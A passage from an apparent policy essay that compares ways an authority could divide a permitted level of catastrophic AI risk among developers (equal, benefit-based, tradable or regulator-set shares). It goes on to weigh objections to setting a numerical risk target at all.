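The authority doesn't have to give every developer the same share. Suppose each halving of risk costs a developer a fixed amount, as in the two-hazard example in route planning. This amount is the same for four developers and six times as high for the fifth, perhaps because it publishes its weights. The first four provide 50%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the industry's benefits to the public, and the fifth provides 5%.

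| Method | Shares of the first four, per million a year | Share of the fifth | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 each | 20 | 108 |
| Shares by benefit | 50, 20, 15 and 10 | 5 | 117 |
| Tradable shares | 10 each | 60 | 104 |
| Regulator keeps 20 in reserve | 16 each | 16 | 110 |

Letting developers trade shares of the permitted risk costs the least, because those that can reduce risk cheaply sell part of their share to the one that can't. But trading saves less than 4% compared with equal shares, and it gives most of the permitted risk to the developer that benefits the public least. A rich company could also buy shares to keep competitors out.

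Trading also makes it profitable to understate risk. Suppose a developer with a share of 20 in a million reports a risk of 5 when its true risk is 20, and sells the other 15. If the buyer and the other developers use their full shares, the true total is 115 in a million, although the reported total is 100.

Dividing the permitted risk among developers according to the benefits they provide seems fair, since the public would get more in return for the risk. It is the most expensive option in this example because the developer with the highest safety costs gets the smallest share. That developer might have to close or stop publishing its weights, which could be the right result. But the authority would have to measure benefits, and if it used revenue, a new company would start with no share.

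A regulator that sets the shares itself can keep a reserve for new companies or newly discovered hazards. In the example, this costs only 2% more than equal shares. But the regulator would need detailed knowledge of each company and would face heavy lobbying. Equal shares need the least information and leave the least room for lobbying, so they are a reasonable default here too.

Companies are unlikely to divide the total acceptable risk among themselves. Fortune (2026) reports Russell as saying that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and investors would remove its leader. An outside authority would therefore have to enforce the shares.

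### Whether to set a number at all

The main argument against a numerical total is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear risk methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, which doesn't hold for a general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about likely attackers and society's weak points.

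Companies would also have a reason to report low figures. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate each stage of a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but small errors in the estimates would still multiply when the stages are combined.

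A precise number can also obscure the value judgements behind it, as participants in the OECD's discussion warned. For extinction, the most important judgement is whether to count future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. That counts only people alive now, and on the same basis a cut 100,000 times smaller would save about 80 lives. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom included future generations and valued that smaller cut at 100 million lives or more. Counting future people makes extinction more than a million times as bad, so a limit based on costs and benefits could be far stricter.

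Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model, so refusing to set a number doesn't avoid them. Some participants in the OECD's discussion pointed out that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits for it.

Politicians can also decide that no level of risk from a particular kind of system is acceptable. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A ban leaves no risk budget to divide, but a ban on superintelligence alone would set no limit on the risk from less capable models.

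A rough estimate can be enough to show that a risk is far too high. The researchers' median of 5%, if spread over a century, is about 0.05% a year, five times the 1 in 10,000 target. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero would conclude that the industry already meets the target. When experts disagree this much, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers probably can't release any highly capable model if they must show that their total risk is below 1 in 10,000, while a regulator probably can't stop one if it must show that the risk is above that level.
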